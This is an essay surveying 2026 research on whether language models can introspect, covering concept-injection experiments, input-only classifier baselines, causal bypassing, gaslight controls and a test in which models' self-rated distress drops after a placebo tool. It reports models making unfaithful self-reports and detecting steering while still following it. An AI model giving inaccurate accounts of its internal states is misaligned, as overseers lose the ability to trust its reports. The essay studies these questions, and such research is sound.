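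Some of a model's behavior does not use the internal state that its reports depend on. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss an experiment in which the model read a Spanish passage while researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but when it continued the passage, it wrote in Spanish.

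Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that many parts of the brain can use. They distinguish this availability from self-monitoring, in which a system evaluates its own states, and consider the evidence for self-monitoring only preliminary. They wanted to know whether the J-space represents the model's confidence, errors and the limits of its knowledge. The Anthropic team has since reported that "damn" appears in the J-space after the model fails to suppress a thought as instructed. Most of the team's other results concern content such as soccer or Spanish, which a model can report without monitoring itself.

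### What the input gives away

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states that one could not work out from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own first-order states, for example that it guessed an answer.

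If the first condition is taken literally, no ordinary report could meet it, because the text and the model's weights together determine the model's activations, so anyone with a copy of the model could run it and inspect them. In practice, researchers ask whether a much simpler process that sees only the input does as well as the model. Singh and colleagues cite a stricter proposal, under which the model must do better than any process an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less.

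One test of the neurofeedback result used classifiers that saw only layer 0, where the model has looked up a vector for each token but not yet processed it in context. These classifiers predicted the labels derived from the first principal component at least as well as the model did. The model could therefore have succeeded by using some property of the sentences that correlated with the labels, such as topic or length.

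For the moral direction, they shuffled the "moral" and "immoral" labels before fitting it. The resulting direction is arbitrary, but a model with access to its activations could in principle still report it. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label, which removes the reason for thinking that the original success required access. The result doesn't rule out some access, though, because a shuffled direction may capture little of the variation in the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found such directions harder to report.

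The same problem affects a 2026 study of conflicting beliefs. Its models read false claims, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and predicted which of three categories described how strongly their activations favored the true answer or the false one. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the true answer and 54% about the false one. A classifier that saw only layer-0 vectors for "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. Gemma 3 27B scored 48% and 42%, and the corresponding classifier scored 57% and 50%. The classifier never saw the false claim, so it must have relied on properties of the two names, perhaps how common they are.

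### Interventions that bypass the state

Concept injection meets the first condition by design, because the activations change while the input does not. Its weakness is that the intervention may reach the report by another route. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, who worked on the experiment with Macbeth's condo preferences, call this causal bypassing. In a diagram, a grounded report looks like this:

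intervention → internal state → report

With causal bypassing, the intervention changes the state and the report separately:

internal state ← intervention → report

The report is accurate whether it comes from the internal state or from cues in the prompt, and the intervention could have the same total effect on it either way. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to apply the intervention while holding the state fixed, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the J-space. Any effect that remains did not pass through the state.

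Fine-tuning has the same problem. Training a model on risky choices might also give it a stored belief that it likes risk, and that belief would remain even if something later removed its taste for risk.

In concept injection, a model may name the injected concept without having detected anything, because injecting a vector for bread makes it more likely to say "bread" in any context. A claim to have detected an injection is harder to explain this way, because nothing about bread implies that an injection took place. Still, the vector could make the model inclined to bring up bread soon, and claiming to detect an injected thought would let it do so.

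Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested whether models report detecting an injected concept because saying yes lets them mention it. One of their prompts invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without saying yes. Another rewarded detection but penalized mentioning any concept. Models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms, so a tendency to mention the concept is unlikely to explain the result.

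A tendency to say yes explains some of the models' reports of injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. While injecting a concept, they also asked whether someone had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, the models said yes to this as often as to the question about themselves. Even at a layer where the two rates differed, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the original question more often than to any of these, so it does seem to detect some injections at such layers.

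### Detecting an anomaly without knowing what it is

Qwen detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14% of trials. Of its wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, whereas partial recognition of the injected concept should have produced related words.

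Lederman and Mahowald found other ways to separate detection from naming. When they put the concept word into the model's earlier reply, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was at an early layer, and after about 43 when it was at a later one. They conclude that models detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and name the right concept only when continued steering pushes them toward it. A model that says "I detect an injected thought about apples" may therefore have detected the injection but made up the concept.

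Singh and colleagues question whether even the first half is about the model's internal states. In Lindsey's design, "my activations were changed" is true on exactly the same trials as "something is unusual". They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which nothing was injected but the prompt imitated an injection. For example, it told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

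When the only options were an injected thought or nothing unusual, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also labeled many gaslight trials as injections. Those errors alone are weak evidence against the models, since "injected thought" was the closer of the two answers. The team added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed near chance and chose the injection option too often, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had also done fairly well with two options, failed with three.

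However, a model needs no introspection to recognize a gaslight trial, because it can read the manipulation in the prompt. A model may fail these trials because it misunderstood the task, favors one answer, or cannot monitor itself. Singh and colleagues do not claim that models lack introspection. They also say that passing the test would not prove that a model introspects, since it could learn the signs of each kind of manipulation without representing its own states as such.

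Macar and colleagues tested whether Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts because their vectors point in a single "say yes" direction. If so, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. The team took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors and, separately, the opposite of that difference. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs.

They traced detection to two groups of features, patterns of activity they identified with a separately trained approximation of the model. "Gate" features promote the answer "No" by default. "Evidence carrier" features in earlier layers respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on the same gates. Largely separate mechanisms in later layers name the concept, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found.

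Later training gives models the ability to distinguish trials with a thought to detect from trials without one. Before chat training, Gemma's replies reported a thought about 40% of the time in both kinds of trial. In another model, OLMo, false alarms fell to almost zero only after preference training, which trains a model to favor one of two replies.

Training also seems to suppress true reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal-related direction from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald similarly found that a model can carry a signal of the injection even when it denies detecting anything. In trials with such denials, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but it fell again in the last layers.

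Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task in which a general tendency to say yes would not help. They showed a model ten labeled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They scored only the first token of its answer, which it produced before it could read anything it had written.

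| Model | Named the right token | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten tokens would be right 10% of the time. The team had kept the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials, so accuracy for concepts in general is probably lower. When they put the concept word in the list instead of injecting the vector, the models rarely picked it out. Random vectors of the same size didn't work either. So neither an odd word nor a disturbance of a certain size was enough in this task, though the gaslight result alone might have suggested that either would be.

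Zou and colleagues found that 32 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, strongly affect whether the model reports an injection. One or two heads in a later layer help select the token it names. When the team restored the 32 heads to their normal outputs, the models answered "none" more often, even though the injected vector was still there.

Singh and colleagues suggest that these results may reflect anomaly detection. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations *is* introspective access, provided the report depends on it internally. Much of this disagreement is over what counts as introspection. Both accounts allow that the injected state may cause the report, but they differ on whether some part of the model must also represent that state as its own.

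### Reports that follow a description

In these experiments, the internal state changed while the text stayed the same. Szeider (2026) did roughly the reverse in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*. A semantic invariance test keeps the situation fixed, changes only how something is described, and checks whether the self-report changes.

He asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data that would pass validation, but the system rejected every submission for a new reason. With each action, the model rated its distress from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress"). It could also call a tool that supposedly relieved "processing strain" and returned the model to a neutral state, but the tool only sent back a message that the reset was complete. In a comparison condition, a different tool reported that the system was running normally.

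| Model | Change in rating after the soothing tool | Change after the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Reported distress fell by an average of 1.17 points after the soothing tool, though no model ever completed the job. Timing may explain some of this drop, because a model that calls for help when its rating is unusually high will tend to give a lower rating next time anyway. Comparison with the neutral tool helps correct for this, and the drop was 0.87 points larger after the soothing tool than after the neutral one.

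The description mattered more than the message. With the soothing description and a plainer message, ratings fell by 1.29 points. In another condition, Szeider told the models to ignore such language and base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell. GPT-5.1 used the tool too rarely to tell whether its ratings fell, and Opus stopped using it.

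Szeider points out that the result has two possible explanations. The models' internal states may not have changed, and the models unfaithfully reported whatever fit a story about relief. Or the description may have changed their internal states, which they then reported correctly, like a patient who takes a sugar pill and truthfully reports less pain. In both cases the rating is a poor guide to how the job is going, but in the second it still reflects the model's internal state.

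Measuring an internal state before and after the tool call would help decide between them. *Don't Ask* shows why the timing matters. It measured the emotion directions during the model's reply, before the rating question was asked, and again just before the model gave its rating. Among the combinations with a clear positive link, the earlier reading explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings and the later one 13.6%. The rating question had shifted the reading by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply, which did not mention emotion, shifted it just as much.

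These results support the idea that words can change the model's internal state, but they don't show that the rating describes that state well. A rating was most closely linked to its own emotion's direction in only 9 of 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the happiness rating followed the direction for interest (0.77) far more closely than the one for happiness (0.10). The later reading is also taken just before the model writes its number, so it may partly reflect that number. Such a rating could affect the model's later behavior, but it is weak evidence about the state behind its earlier behavior.

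### How these controls compare with those for animals

Many of these controls have a counterpart in the animal experiments.

| Alternative explanation | Control with animals | Control with language models |
|---|---|---|
| The stimulus gives the answer away | Switch to new stimuli | See how well a classifier does with the input alone |
| Some other cue goes along with the state | Start a trial without a picture to remember | Inject a state and leave the text unchanged |
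| The subject observes its own behavior | Offer the choice before the test | Score only the first token |
| The subject favors one response | Compare chosen tests with forced ones | Ask the same question about another model |

Experiments on models often rule out external cues better than the animal experiments do. Hampton's monkeys could see that no picture had appeared, but a model's prompt is identical whether or not experimenters inject a vector into its activations. The animal experiments have the advantage of testing an ordinary event, forgetting a picture, whereas an injected vector puts a model into a state that it might never reach by itself. Success at detecting such vectors doesn't show that a model can report its ordinary uncertainty or preferences.

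Access to a model's internals helps most in distinguishing the strength of a memory from a separate representation of that strength, which choices alone could not do. Zou and colleagues came close to changing one without the other when they left the injected vector in place and restored the heads that affect whether the model reports it. Inactivating part of a monkey's prefrontal cortex is similar, but it affects far more cells and gives much less control over what changes.

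The first-order explanation that critics offered for the monkeys also works here. The heads may pass a signal along without representing anything about the model. Singh and colleagues describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be reliable even though it does no monitoring in their sense of the word.

Zou and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would go further. The internal signal should respond to different kinds of abnormal processing, and it should track the abnormality even when the usual cue is absent. The model should also use the signal for other purposes, such as hedging an answer or changing what it does. They cite a study that trained a model to detect steering, and the model detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. According to them, the study also found that detecting steering and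 resisting it are separate abilities, so a model may correctly report that it is being steered and still follow the steering.
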